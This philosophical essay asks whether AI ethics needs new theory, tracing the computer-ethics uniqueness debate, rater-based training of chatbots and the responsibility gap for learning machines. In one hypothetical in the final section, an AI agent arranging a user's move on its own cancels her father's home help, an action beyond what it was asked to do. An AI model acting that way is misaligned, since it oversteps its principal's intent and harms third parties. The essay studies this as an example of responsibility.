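# Whether the Ethics of AI Differs from Ordinary Ethics When Communities' Values Conflict and Change

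## What it would mean for the ethics of AI to differ

The ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of moral philosophy about how people should judge, design and guide AI systems. Philosophers disagree about whether it needs its own ethical theory or whether people only need to apply carefully the ethics they already use in medicine, business and war. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, the philosopher Johnson asked whether computers called for a "new ethics" or raised old issues in a new form. The reach of AI systems raises a further question, because a single product can serve people in most countries, whose communities hold values that conflict with one another and change over time.

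Both questions come up in an ordinary exchange with a chatbot. A woman writes that a firm abroad has offered her a job she has wanted for years. Her parents are nearly eighty, her father has trouble with the stairs, and she is their only child. She asks whether to go or to stay and care for them. Friends, priests and advice columnists have long answered such letters, and the standards for judging their answers seem to apply to a machine too: attention to her circumstances, honesty about the drawbacks of each choice, and some restraint in telling another adult how to live. But a friend knows her and answers once, while the company behind the chatbot shapes in advance the answers to everyone who sends such a message. Some of these people come from families who think a daughter fails her parents by leaving, others come from families who think parents would be wrong to ask her to stay, and some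 of those families will think differently in twenty years.

A value is something a person or group holds to be worth protecting or pursuing, such as loyalty to parents or independence. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, for instance that an only child lives near her parents once they are frail. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, which may or may not express a value. The woman may rank the job first because she prizes independence, or because it pays more. A community is a group whose members share norms and hold one another to them. She may belong to several, such as her parents' congregation and her profession, and there may be disagreement about her both between these communities and within each one. Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, points out that communities of almost any size contain subgroups with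 different moral views, and that urbanisation, education and the growth of civil rights keep forcing communities to reassess their positions.

### Where the chatbot's answer comes from

The chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text and, in some products, takes actions. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of books, websites and other writing, while a program adjusts the model's numerical settings to improve the predictions. After this stage the model can continue a letter about ageing parents in many voices, dutiful or rebellious, but it has no settled manner of answering. It acquires one through further training, in which people first write sample answers for it to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, usually under the developer's instructions. The developer uses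 these comparisons to train a second model to score answers as the raters would, and adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores. (Some developers also have AI models do part of the rating, following written principles.) This training gives the model a set of defaults, which are what it does when the user has given no instruction on the point. If the woman mentions neither her country nor her religion, the default determines whether the reply begins with her career, her father's stairs or a question about what she wants.

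That default can arise without anyone choosing it as a moral position. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer a reply that encourages her to go. A common formula puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. A 70–30 split then gives the encouraging reply a lead of about 0.85. Training on those scores pushes the model towards encouragement for every user who asks, and the lead is the same whether the other 30 raters were careless, undecided, or members of communities where leaving is shameful. Alignment means making an AI system behave in accordance with chosen intentions, values or rules. In this example the majority of raters made that choice, and the developer who picked and instructed them may never have considered daughters in this position.

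### Levels of ethics, and what it is to apply one

How the chatbot should reply is a question in applied ethics, the moral study of particular practices such as medicine or the use of AI. Normative theory gives a general account of what makes acts right or wrong in any setting. A utilitarian would compare how well everyone affected would fare if the daughter goes and if she stays. A Kantian would ask whether she could will the principle behind her choice as a rule for everybody. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are, whether they can be true, and what would make them true. If one neighbour says the daughter has a duty to stay and another denies it, a metaethicist asks whether one of them must be mistaken.

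All of this differs from recording what people decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of MoralDM, a program that combines utilitarian reasoning with fixed duties where "sacred values" are at stake. Its designers tested it against psychological studies of how most people decide particular cases. The encyclopedia objects that agreement with the majority makes the program a model of how people judge (descriptive ethics) and doesn't show how they should judge. Likewise, a survey in which most users would stay with their parents wouldn't show whether they should.

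Mid-level principles lie between ethical theory and particular cases. The best-known list comes from medical ethics, where Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four in 1979: autonomy, beneficence (improving the welfare of others), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm to them) and justice. Doing applied ethics from such a short list is called principlism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, Beauchamp describes himself as a rule-utilitarian and Childress as a Christian deontologist (someone who thinks duties do not rest on good consequences alone), yet they wrote the list together. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had a similar experience on an American commission on research with human subjects, whose members agreed fairly easily on difficult cases while disagreeing thoroughly about theory. The chatbot's maker can therefore still have guidance when utilitarians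 and Kantians disagree, though this does not prove that theory is useless, since people can reach the same verdict for bad reasons as well as good ones.

In *applied ethics need not mean applying ethical systems*, Levine complains that discussions of AI often go wrong by treating ethical systems as algorithms. He describes how technologists commonly apply utilitarianism and Kantianism to a problem, find that they give different answers, and conclude that ethics is unresolved. He admires applied ethics that starts from the details of a real situation and the difficulties of the people who work in it.

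"Using the ethics we have" can mean several things, which Beauchamp sorts by where applied ethics gets its content. On an external account, a practice gets its standards from outside, whether from law, religion, public opinion, common morality or philosophical theory. A developer who reasons this way might take the principle that one should respect the choices of competent adults and apply it to the woman's letter. Beauchamp doubts that any philosophical theory is enough on its own, because such theories are more contested than the everyday morality they are supposed to explain.

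On an internal account, the norms come from the practice itself. Physicians, for instance, take on the values of medicine as they train, and learn from them what a good physician does. But a practice can have bad standards or none. When abuses in social research came to light in the late 1960s, psychologists discovered that their profession had no adequate rules about deceiving the people they studied. Chatbot makers work in a far younger field and have even less tradition to draw on, although they can borrow from counselling or journalism.

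Mixed accounts combine the two, holding that a profession has its own norms but that the wider society authorises it to practise only if it also honours society's standards. Llorca Albareda and Rueda (2023), in *Divide and Rule?*, recommend a mixture for the ethics of technology, arguing that fields such as AI ethics share many problems with neighbouring fields but also have features that only close study of a particular technology reveals. Beauchamp is more critical of the version that H. Tristram Engelhardt developed, in which all moral content comes from particular communities such as Orthodox Judaism or Roman Catholicism. He objects that it leaves nobody able to judge across communities and cannot explain how a society of many communities should make public policy. The second problem is especially serious for a worldwide chatbot, because its default behaviour works as a common policy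 for people who share no tradition.

Beauchamp treats method separately from content. One can apply a general rule to a case, or reason by analogy from settled cases, as judges do with precedents. Neither method is enough alone. A rule about competent adults does not specify how to treat frail parents, and an analogy between the chatbot and a family doctor is useless until someone identifies which similarity matters. Many writers therefore adopt what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust principles and judgments about cases until they fit one another, and expect to keep adjusting. Beauchamp observes that even a good fit does not guarantee sound judgments, because a set of prejudices can also be coherent.

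### Three things called "AI ethics"

Most writing on the ethics of AI concerns how people should make and use it, such as whether a company should offer family advice at all and whether it may keep the letters. Ratti calls this "ethics and AI" in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*. Its practitioners judge a system's tasks and goals by existing moral commitments, and they can do much of this without examining how the system works internally.

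Other researchers ask which rules to build into a system, which Ratti calls "ethics in AI". They work on the data the system learns from, the procedure by which it learns, and the resulting model. His example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, defended it using calibration, which requires that a given score correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every racial group. The newsroom ProPublica judged it by predictive equality, which requires that people who do not reoffend be equally likely in every group to be wrongly labelled high-risk. The program needed changing by the second measure but not by the first, so a moral disagreement about fairness had become a choice of formula. Ethics in AI also includes machine ethics. Susan Anderson, a pioneer of the field quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia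 of Philosophy, describes its aim as a machine that follows an ideal ethical principle, or a set of them, in deciding what to do.

An ethics that a system might hold as its own would be something further. An essay in the journal IDEES describes the aspiration to build artificial moral agents, which could make ethical decisions without human intervention. But a thermostat also acts without intervention, and nobody credits it with convictions about warmth. A chatbot whose training leads it to recommend staying with one's parents has a rule about filial duty built in; whether it could hold a view about filial duty, and under what conditions, is a separate dispute. (Ratti's own third category, "ethics of AI", is not about this. He means the study of how AI systems and human practices such as medicine or education shape each other, which remains an ethics for people.)

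People who argue about whether AI ethics is special often have different versions of the question in mind. Someone may think, without contradiction, that ordinary morality is enough for the company that sells a chatbot and that an artificial moral agent, if one existed, would raise problems no moralist has faced.

### Four strengths of the claim

*Foundational issues in information ethics* (Himma, 2007) separates the different claims philosophers were making when they called computer ethics unique. "AI ethics is different" can likewise mean that AI brings new cases, or that it requires new mid-level rules, a new normative theory, or a new metaethics. Each claim is stronger than the one before, because accepting it means giving up more of the ethics we have.

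New cases are easy to find, but not all of them require new rules. Suppose an engineer at the chatbot company, reading stored conversations to look for faults, recognises the daughter as the child of an old neighbour and learns that she is thinking of leaving. This situation is new, since columnists and priests never had strangers reading the letters of millions of people to repair a machine. Yet the engineer needs no new rule to know that he must not telephone her father, because the duty to keep a confidence already applies to him.

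Himma distinguishes two possibilities for cases that fit less easily. Under his epistemological thesis, existing principles settle the problem, but we cannot see how because the analogies that usually guide us fail. His normative thesis is stronger, holding that existing theories do not cover the problem at all, so even a perfectly intelligent observer could not use them to resolve it. Being bewildered by a new machine is some evidence for the epistemological thesis but very little for the normative one.

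New cases do not by themselves make a new discipline either. In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, Walter Maner, one of the firmest advocates of a separate field, gives a graded list of reasons for studying computer ethics. One reason is that it raises novel issues. A later one is that its novel and transformed issues are numerous and coherent enough to define a new field, which Maner offers only "hopefully as a theoretical possibility". Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, reply that a discipline does not inherit uniqueness from its topic. Abortion and the profit motive raise problems of their own, yet philosophers have been able to treat them by adapting older theories.

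New mid-level rules can likewise arrive without new theory. In medicine, this happens through what Beauchamp calls specification, which means narrowing a general norm by stating who should follow it, when and how. Doctors begin with respect for the autonomy of competent persons. That principle doesn't cover patients who have lost competence, so doctors add a rule that one should follow the instructions a patient wrote while competent. Because some instructions are vague, they add that instructions bind only if they are clear and address the situation at hand. Each new rule gets its authority from the original principle. A chatbot's maker could similarly derive from honesty the rule that no user should be left believing a human being wrote the reply. Ratti makes a similar argument about explainability, the demand that people be able to learn why a system produced a given output. It is the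 only principle in the field that looks specific to AI, and he thinks it reduces to justice, respect for autonomy and the importance of trust.

Beauchamp, though, allows specification only when there is a transparent connection between the new rule and the old norm. If AI produced a moral demand that everyone recognised but nobody could trace to an existing principle, there would be a real case for new theory. *Method in Computer Ethics* says that new practices may create new values, or make old ones conflict in ways moral theory has not dealt with, and that part of the philosopher's job is then to amend the theory. This is a reason to keep looking for such a demand, but it does not show that anyone has found one.

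Floridi and Sanders believe that computing does justify a new normative theory, which they call information ethics. Most familiar theories attend to the person who acts or to the act. Environmental ethics shifted attention to whatever is on the receiving end, and extended moral concern to all living things. Information ethics extends it again, to every entity considered as a body of information, and it counts the impoverishment of the whole "infosphere" as evil. On this view the daughter's stored letters would have some moral claim of their own, though a minimal one that other considerations could override. Many readers will find that hard to accept, and Floridi and Sanders concede that the theory is not immediately useful for solving particular problems. But suppose it is right. The question of what makes any moral theory right would stand where it stood before. A philosopher who thinks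 that moral claims state objective facts could adopt information ethics, and so could one who thinks that they express attitudes. (Floridi and Sanders speak of enriching "metaethical" discourse, but they use the word loosely, for any comparison among moral theories.)

AI might also lead us to revise ethical theory without requiring a separate ethics for AI. *Confucian Robotic Ethics* quotes Michael and Susan Anderson's expectation that machine ethics could uncover problems in current theories by making ethics more precise than ever before. If a programmer finds that a utilitarian rule gives a machine absurd instructions, the rule probably gives people absurd instructions too, and the corrected rule would apply to both.

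The remaining possibility is that AI requires a new metaethics. Himma's "meta-ethical thesis" is narrower than the term usually implies. It concerns whether acts involving computers need categories beyond obligatory, permissible, good and supererogatory (good beyond the call of duty), and he sees little reason to think they do. A new metaethics in the full sense would have to show that AI alters what moral claims are or what could make them true, and it is hard to think of a proposal that would qualify. Someone might suggest that an AI system with standards of its own would have moral truths of its own, different from ours. But this only extends moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a group's or person's standards, to a new kind of speaker. The disagreement among the chatbot's users does not require a new metaethics either, because two views much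 older than chatbots can explain it. One is relativism. The other is value pluralism, which holds that there are several basic values that can conflict and cannot be reduced to one, so loyalty and independence may both have a real claim on the daughter.

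## Whether computers raised new moral problems

Between about 1985 and 2003, philosophers discussing ordinary computers made many of the arguments now made about AI. The programs they discussed kept bank accounts, hospital records and airline bookings by following steps that a programmer had written out. None of these programs learned from data or wrote letters of advice, but they were strange enough then that people disagreed about whether old moral rules could cover them.

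### Policy vacuums and conceptual muddles

James Moor's 1985 essay *What Is Computer Ethics?* gave the debate its vocabulary. Moor argued that computers give people new capabilities and therefore new choices, and that often there is no policy for making those choices, or only one that seems inadequate. He called this a policy vacuum. For example, when telephone companies first became able to show people who was calling, nobody had settled what protection the companies owed to callers who wanted to stay anonymous.

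Moor thought that applying an ethical theory was seldom enough to fill a policy vacuum, because the concepts involved are often muddled too. His main example is the ownership of software. Suppose a firm writes a program that schedules nurses' shifts, and a rival, without seeing the firm's code, writes one that follows the same steps. If a program is the expression of an idea, like a novel, then copyright law is appropriate and the rival is innocent, because it wrote its own text. If a program is a process for changing the internal state of a machine, patent law fits better and the rival may have infringed. Johnson mentions a third possibility, that a program is a series of "mental steps" which a person could in principle think through, and which perhaps nobody should own. Three judges who fully agreed that stealing is wrong could still reach different verdicts on the rival if each held a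 different view of what a program is. According to Moor, the choice between these views even affects what the facts are, since it determines when two programs count as the same.

In *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, Moor (1998) describes how American copyright law came to cover computer programs. Early in the twentieth century, an attempt to copyright piano rolls had failed because people could not read them. In the 1960s programmers began to submit printouts of their programs, which people could read, although they wanted to protect the version inside the machine. Copyright gradually expanded to cover that version too, and then programs built into chips. Johnson thinks there was no predetermined right answer about what a program was, and that lawmakers partly made software what it is by deciding how to treat it. The old rules about property still mattered, but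 they did not settle that decision.

Moor reserves the term computer ethics for problems in which the computer is essentially involved and people are unsure what to do. The theft of computers from an office doesn't qualify, because people already know that stealing is wrong. He expected many problems that do qualify because of what he called logical malleability, meaning that people can shape a computer to do anything they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical operations. As computers spread from one activity to the next, they can change the questions people ask about each. In the 1984 American election, television networks used computers to project the result and announced the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. This changed the question from how efficiently computers count votes to what makes an election fair.

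Among the four strengths of the claim that AI ethics is different, Moor's position is moderate. He thinks computers bring new cases and require new rules of intermediate generality, but he relies on existing theory to say what is good and what rights people have. He writes that "new values emerge", but his example is creating software, a new thing that people value for old reasons such as usefulness and profit. In the later essay he grants that medicine has policy vacuums too, such as how to treat brain-dead patients. He thinks computing stands out for the range, depth and novelty of the problems it keeps producing, which is a difference of degree.

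He was arguing partly against people who saw nothing special in computers, a view he calls "Routine Ethics". *On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics* (1990) comes close to this view. It argues that fears about computerised records are exaggerated and that computers are only tangential to privacy, which they can enhance as well as diminish. They certainly can enhance it, but as Walter Maner pointed out in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, cheap encryption has changed the argument about privacy, because people now also worry about how much criminals can hide. Computers are hardly tangential to privacy if they can both take it away and provide it in unlimited amounts.

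### Maner's argument from missing analogies

Maner wanted to establish something stronger than Moor's position. He ranked six reasons for studying computer ethics, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. It makes people behave like responsible professionals.
2. It teaches them to avoid abuses and catastrophes.
3. Computing keeps creating temporary policy vacuums.
4. Computing permanently transforms some ethical issues, so that they need independent study.
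5. Computing creates novel ethical issues that need special study.
6. The novel and transformed issues are numerous and coherent enough to define a new field.

He rejects the appeal to responsible behaviour because knowing what is right does not reliably make people do it. Stories of catastrophe don't satisfy him either, since they show students what to avoid and give them nothing to imitate. He accepts that policy vacuums justify the subject, although anyone who studied them would be chasing a moving target. His own aim is to show that computing creates novel issues. An issue is unique to computing, in his sense, if it essentially involves computer technology, exploits some unique property of that technology, and would not have arisen without it. (For some of his examples he claims only that the issue would not have arisen in its present, highly altered form.)

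His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some moral problems involving computers have no satisfactory analogy outside computing.
2. People deal with unfamiliar problems by carrying over their intuitions from similar familiar ones, so where there is no analogy, the intuitions do not carry over.
3. Therefore these problems force people to find new values, new principles and new ways of thinking.

One of Maner's examples is the failure of a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., on 19 September 1989. The system kept track of dates by counting the days since 1 January 1900, and it stored the count in sixteen binary digits. Half of the 65,536 possible combinations were reserved for negative numbers, so the highest count it could store was 32,767, and 19 September was day 32,768. The entire system collapsed, and the hospital had to work by hand for a long period. Maner finds the comparison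 with a car's mechanical odometer unsatisfactory. An odometer also runs out of digits and returns to zero, but the car's engine and brakes go on working, whereas one corrupted number in a computer can bring down everything connected to it.

In another example, a bank programmer steals by writing a few lines of code that move half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own. He gains $6,000 a year, while each customer loses six cents. Each transfer costs far less than half a cent, and the scheme needs no attention once it is running. Maner calls this "a kind of stealing that requires no taking", meaning that the thief takes too little from each owner for them to care.

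The premise that such cases have no satisfactory analogy depends heavily on what Maner counts as satisfactory. He reasonably requires that moral intuitions transfer readily from the analogy, but he also requires that it involve a machine other than a computer. This rules out comparisons with people and institutions, where most of our moral intuitions come from. If a hospital gives one pharmacist the only key to the medicine store and she falls ill, a small failure stops everything, and people can easily judge that the managers should have had a second key. Other machines can also fail as the one in Washington did. A single faulty switch, for example, can cut the power to a whole building. People who make patients depend on one fragile part ought to test it and have a backup, whether the part is a key, a switch or a sixteen-digit number.

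The theft is even less puzzling. Moor describes a very similar one, in which a programmer collected the fractions of a cent left over when his bank rounded off interest, and he calls it "an ordinary case of stealing". The programmer takes money that isn't his, without permission, and conceals it. For centuries, people who clipped slivers of silver from the edges of coins were considered thieves. An old mechanical petrol pump even meets Maner's demand for an analogy with a machine. Its owner could set it to deliver a thimbleful less than the dial shows. He would then cheat every customer without further effort, no driver would miss the petrol, and the small gains would add up over many sales. Computers make this kind of fraud easier and extend its reach. Banks therefore need new ways to detect it, which is the policy question Moor sees in the case, but they don't need a new account of why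 it is wrong.

Maner has a better example in the copying of software. Unlike a photocopy, the copy is identical to the original, and the owner still has the original afterwards. A university administrator had called software piracy ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting, and Maner replies that it makes a moral difference whether the owner loses anything. Many people are unsure about such copying, but they are unsure in the same way about someone who slips into a half-empty concert without a ticket and takes nobody's seat. The comparison doesn't settle whether copying is wrong, because people disagree about the concert too, but it suggests that their uncertainty about how one can wrong a person without depriving them of anything is older than computers.

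The three conditions for uniqueness also fail to identify moral novelty, because they concern where an issue comes from. Driving past a school at a hundred miles an hour essentially involves cars, depends on what is special about cars, and would not happen without them, but it is wrong for the familiar reason that people may not endanger children for their own convenience.

The premise about intuitions has a different weakness. People can reach a judgment without an analogy by applying a principle directly, as Maner himself does. He argues that because computers are so easy to adapt, we have a clear duty on Kantian grounds to make them accessible, for example to a paraplegic who could operate one with a pointing device attached to the head. He says we have no comparable duty for any other machine, yet he derives this one from Kant. A case can therefore lack an analogy and still fall under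 an existing theory.

Maner comes closest to challenging an ethical theory when he discusses how small programming errors can have enormous effects. A missing hyphen in a guidance program once led controllers to destroy a Venus probe worth $18.5 million. Utilitarians have to predict an act's consequences to judge it, and Maner thinks this disproportion between error and effect gives them a special difficulty. The difficulty is real, but utilitarians have never been able to foresee everything and usually work with probabilities. If tiny errors may be ruinous, their theory implies that programmers should test more thoroughly, which Maner also recommends.

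Even if both premises were true, they would not show that new values and principles are needed. Himma cites Maner's argument for the epistemological thesis, which leaves open whether existing principles are adequate. Gotterbarn and Rogerson (1997), in *Computer Ethics*, object that Maner has not shown that the unique features of his cases make traditional norms irrelevant to them. They accept an evolutionary reading of "computer ethics is unique," on which computers create situations where people must work hard to apply traditional ethics. But they consider it unproven that the methods and fundamental principles of ethics have themselves become inadequate, which is the revolutionary reading.

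They also criticize Krystyna Gorniak, who predicted that computers would lead to a new ethical theory, as she thought the printing press had led to those of Bentham and Kant. She argued that computer ethics has to be global, and that Kantianism cannot fill this role because it arose in the West and is not universally accepted. Gotterbarn and Rogerson find this unconvincing, and requiring universal acceptance does seem too strong. A principle can be correct even if many people reject it, and Gorniak's new theory would also fail the requirement when it first appeared. But she did notice the real problem of what rules a worldwide system should follow when its users share no moral tradition.

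### New species of old problems

Johnson took a position between these camps. She proposed that the ethical issues raised by computers are new species of traditional moral issues. Each belongs to a familiar genus, such as privacy, harm, property or responsibility, but has some new feature that makes the familiar norms hard to apply. She thinks the connection with older morality is unavoidable, because without it nobody would recognise an issue as moral. If creatures from space behaved oddly among us, we would have no basis for calling their behaviour immoral unless it resembled something like killing or lying.

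The new features come from what she calls the instrumentation of action, the physical means by which people do things. A person alone in a room can release a virus that disrupts thousands of lives by pressing a few keys. A customer who pays in an automated shop also creates a lasting record, which the shop can combine with others into a profile. Spoken words normally vanish once heard, but words in an email remain unless someone deletes them. Traditional norms were based on the older physical arrangements. A person might reasonably forgive a cruel remark, assuming it would soon be forgotten, but would have to reconsider if anybody could retrieve it in ten years.

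Johnson agrees with traditionalists that people should draw on the norms they have, but she objects to simply extending them. One of her reasons is that people must first decide what the new thing resembles, and she says this choice often hides the moral decision. An email might be like a letter, a postcard or a telephone call, and each comparison implies a different degree of privacy. A website that places a cookie (a small file that lets the site recognise a returning visitor) on someone's computer might be like a shop assistant who asks for a postcode or like a camera that follows customers round the shop.

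Her other reason is that copying existing arrangements assumes that they are ideal. When software was new, many people in computing noticed that everyone could have a copy without the holder of the original losing anything, and they hoped for something better than ordinary property. A lawmaker who looked only for the closest existing property rule would never have considered their proposal. This is a good objection to moral laziness, but it doesn't support a new theory, because the people who wanted free software appealed to the general benefit, a very traditional moral consideration. Johnson herself concludes that computers do not require new ethical theories or systems.

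Moor thought Johnson's metaphor of genus and species made the older categories look too stable. "The novelty of the species sometimes infects the genus!" he wrote, and his example was the history of privacy in the United States. Privacy originally meant protection from officials physically entering people's houses. In the 1960s and 1970s it came to include freedom from government interference in decisions about contraception and abortion, and since then databases have shifted attention to the control of personal information. Johnson's account can accommodate this, since she accepts that new species sometimes challenge the old categories. The extension to contraception and abortion had nothing to do with computers, so a category can change this way without a new machine.

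Floridi and Sanders raise a more awkward problem for Johnson, which is that the word "species" does not indicate how much a new moral problem differs from older ones. Some new species might differ so much that they need an approach of their own, as Maner believed, while others might differ in ways that theorists can ignore. One has to examine the cases individually to tell, and at least the hospital failure and the half-cent theft strongly resemble older wrongs.

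### Too much in one subject

Donald Gotterbarn, a software engineer and writer on ethics, thought computer ethics was defined too broadly. His objection was similar to saying that a murder with a scalpel isn't a problem for medical ethics merely because surgeons use scalpels. He wanted computer ethics to cover only actions that the individual computing professional controls, and he thought all other moral problems involving computers had analogies in traditional ethics. In his view, a thief who uses a computer to rob a bank is a subject for the ethics of theft, while an engineer who releases a hospital system without testing its calendar has failed in a professional duty. Gotterbarn put this approach into practice when he helped write the Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code of ethics and led the team behind a 1999 code for software engineers.

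Floridi and Sanders call this the professional approach, one of five positions in their map of the debate. They credit it with useful codes and courses, but deny that it can be the whole of computer ethics, because questions about privacy, accuracy and access affect everyone who lives with computers. Gotterbarn's defenders could answer that every citizen is now a kind of computing professional, but then the term would no longer distinguish professionals from other people.

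The most pessimistic position on Floridi and Sanders's map is the "no resolution approach", which they associate with Donn Parker. Parker asked lawyers, accountants, philosophers and computer specialists to vote on whether people in short scenarios had acted unethically. Many of the votes were close, and he concluded that there was no such subject as computer ethics. Gotterbarn and Rogerson point out that his panels agreed about many of the scenarios, which he then ignored. A split vote also doesn't show that a question has no answer. Floridi and Sanders compare Parker's reasoning to asking supporters of two cricket teams who will win and concluding from their conflicting replies that neither team can.

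They call Maner's position radical and Johnson's conservative. Against Maner they argue that none of his cases is uncontroversially unique, and that it would be surprising if any important moral issue had no connection with the rest of ethics. They complain that the conservative approach does not specify which traditional theory to apply, and so leaves people to choose by habit or convenience. That is true, but it is also true of medical ethics, where people who disagree about theory have worked productively from shared principles. They also complain that conservatives ask what ethics can do for computing but not whether computing can contribute to ethics. This leads to the fifth position, the innovative approach, which is their own information ethics. The possibility that computing might improve ethical theory is a reason to keep an open mind, but it does not show that anyone needs the new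 theory to resolve a case like the hospital failure.

### Distinctive without being unique

Much of the argument over whether computers raised unique moral problems was also about whether those problems justified special university courses and journals or could stay in ordinary ethics classes. Himma notes that a number of theorists have tried to justify the field by claiming that its problems are unique, but he examines the uniqueness claim separately, in several versions. One version, the property thesis, is that computers have moral properties found in no other non-living artefact, such as some form of moral standing. Even if this were true, existing theories might adequately explain how to treat a thing with moral standing.

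A field can also be worth having when its problems are not unique. Herman Tavani, who reviewed the debate and found both sides' arguments inadequate, argues that computer-ethical issues deserve attention whether or not they are unique. Floridi and Sanders mention a more practical reason, that the subject requires specialised knowledge. Even someone with a good grasp of general ethics will have trouble deciding whether the Washington hospital's programmers were negligent or unlucky if she does not know how a computer stores numbers. AI has revived a further dispute over whether this justifies a separate field for every important technology.

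The philosopher Paula Boddington has tried to replace the question of whether AI's moral problems are unique with the more useful question of whether they are distinctive. The University of Oxford's *Is AI Ethics Special?*, a page from the research project on which she worked, argues that AI presents challenges that are distinctive "even if not necessarily unique". AI develops too fast for codes and regulations to keep up, as do other technologies. It uses masses of data about people, as does genomics, where each person's DNA supplies three billion data points. It can also separate the people who build a system so widely from its effects that responsibility becomes unclear, which already happens in worldwide scientific collaborations that handle sensitive data. AI can be distinctive because it combines these challenges, just as a doctor may recognise a disease by a combination of symptoms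 that each occur in other diseases.

*Ethics and AI Issues* reaches a similar result by applying Richard Mason's 1986 framework, which sorted the ethical problems of information systems into privacy, accuracy, property and access. These categories still fit AI, apart from a new set of societal issues, but many things that were only possible in 1986 now happen. The fit counts against the idea that AI needs a new list of values. However, categories this broad might fit almost anything, so the fit is weak evidence that nothing important is new.

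The challenges are no easier for being distinctive of AI rather than unique to it. The Oxford project counts among them the hype around AI and its use to enhance, supplement or replace human work, which leads people to idealise both human judgment and the machine's. Another concerns professional ethics, which usually assumes that professionals know and can control what they provide. The programmers of the Washington hospital's system could have found the fault by reading their code and working out when the count would pass 32,767, but the developers of a language model cannot read its code to find out what it will advise a daughter with ageing parents, because no programmer wrote that advice.

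## Responsibility and moral standards when an AI system acts

If a chatbot gives the daughter poor advice about her parents, she still makes the decision herself. But an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or an email account, can carry out a long task without asking anyone. Suppose she told an agent to arrange her move abroad, and it cancelled her father's home help because the bill was in her name. No person would have decided to cancel it. Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven write in *Ethics of AI* that AI differs from other technology in two ways. It can start a course of events, as the agent did here, and it is opaque, in that even a system's developers usually cannot explain a particular output. They deny that AI systems are moral agents, and they think these two features mostly make familiar problems worse. Other philosophers think the features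 produce harms for which nobody is responsible, and that familiar ethics cannot handle such harms.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users know from instructions, even unwritten ones, what a device will do, so they take over control of it and accept the consequences. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which discovers by experiment that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. The parents did not choose a dog that gallops, and no programmer instructed it to gallop.

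More careful programming would not remove such mistakes, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors in order to learn. Another of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The designers may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but they cannot say whom the lifts will strand before then. The argument runs as follows:

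1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she could control and foresee what caused it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot control or foresee the particular things it learns to do.
3. The machine cannot itself be responsible.
4. Therefore some harms that learning machines cause have nobody responsible for them.

Matthias defends the premises about control and foresight. He sets aside whether the machine itself is responsible, because his subject is the people around it, but the conclusion also depends on the machine not being responsible.

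Harms with nobody to blame are common, so the conclusion that nobody is responsible isn't alarming by itself. Matthias mentions a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Himmelreich knew of no exact definition that separated a responsibility gap from such bad luck, and he proposed one in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). By his definition, a gap exists when something that can decide and act, but is not a moral agent, causes a harm for which no one is responsible, although a human being who did the same thing would have been responsible. A flood doesn't open a gap because it can't decide anything. But Himmelreich admits that his definition also covers animals, so a dog that bites a postman might open one, in which case responsibility gaps existed thousands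 of years before AI.

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reject the premise that responsibility requires control. They describe a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car when it hit her, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. They think a person is responsible if they helped to cause the harm, were able to weigh the options and decide, and knew or should have known what might happen. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, aware that such weapons sometimes kill civilians, is responsible for the same reason as the driver.

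Himmelreich grants for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and asks what a commander has to control. In his example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He says that a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't. The commander doesn't control this particular bombing, because in many similar situations the drone would have recognised the surrender. But she does control whether people in the region risk being attacked by mistake, because they face that risk whenever she sends the drone and don't face it when she keeps the drone on the ground.

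A defender of the responsibility gap could answer that she is then responsible for the risk and not for the deaths. A drunk driver is in a similar position, since he controls whether he endangers people but not whether one of them steps into the road. Philosophers have long argued over whether he is more to blame if he hits someone than if he gets home safely, and the same question arises with learning machines.

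The premise about foresight seems too strict. In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that designers know statistically how their machines behave, for instance that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He rejects it because such a figure does not rule out errors. But people are often responsible for harms they can predict only statistically. If a company sells 10,000 robot dogs and expects one in a thousand to knock over a child, it knows that about ten children will be hurt, and not knowing which children does not excuse it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) makes the related point that a weapon's programmers decide when and how it learns and can predict its behaviour in general terms.

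Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a responsibility gap is still possible when a system causes harm that nobody could have expected. But they argue that developers who cannot predict a system's decisions must think harder than other engineers about what might go wrong. Ignorance of a danger excuses a developer only if she has looked for it. A company that has looked carefully and still missed a danger is like a drug maker whose trials could not have revealed a rare side effect, and people already have ways of thinking about such cases.

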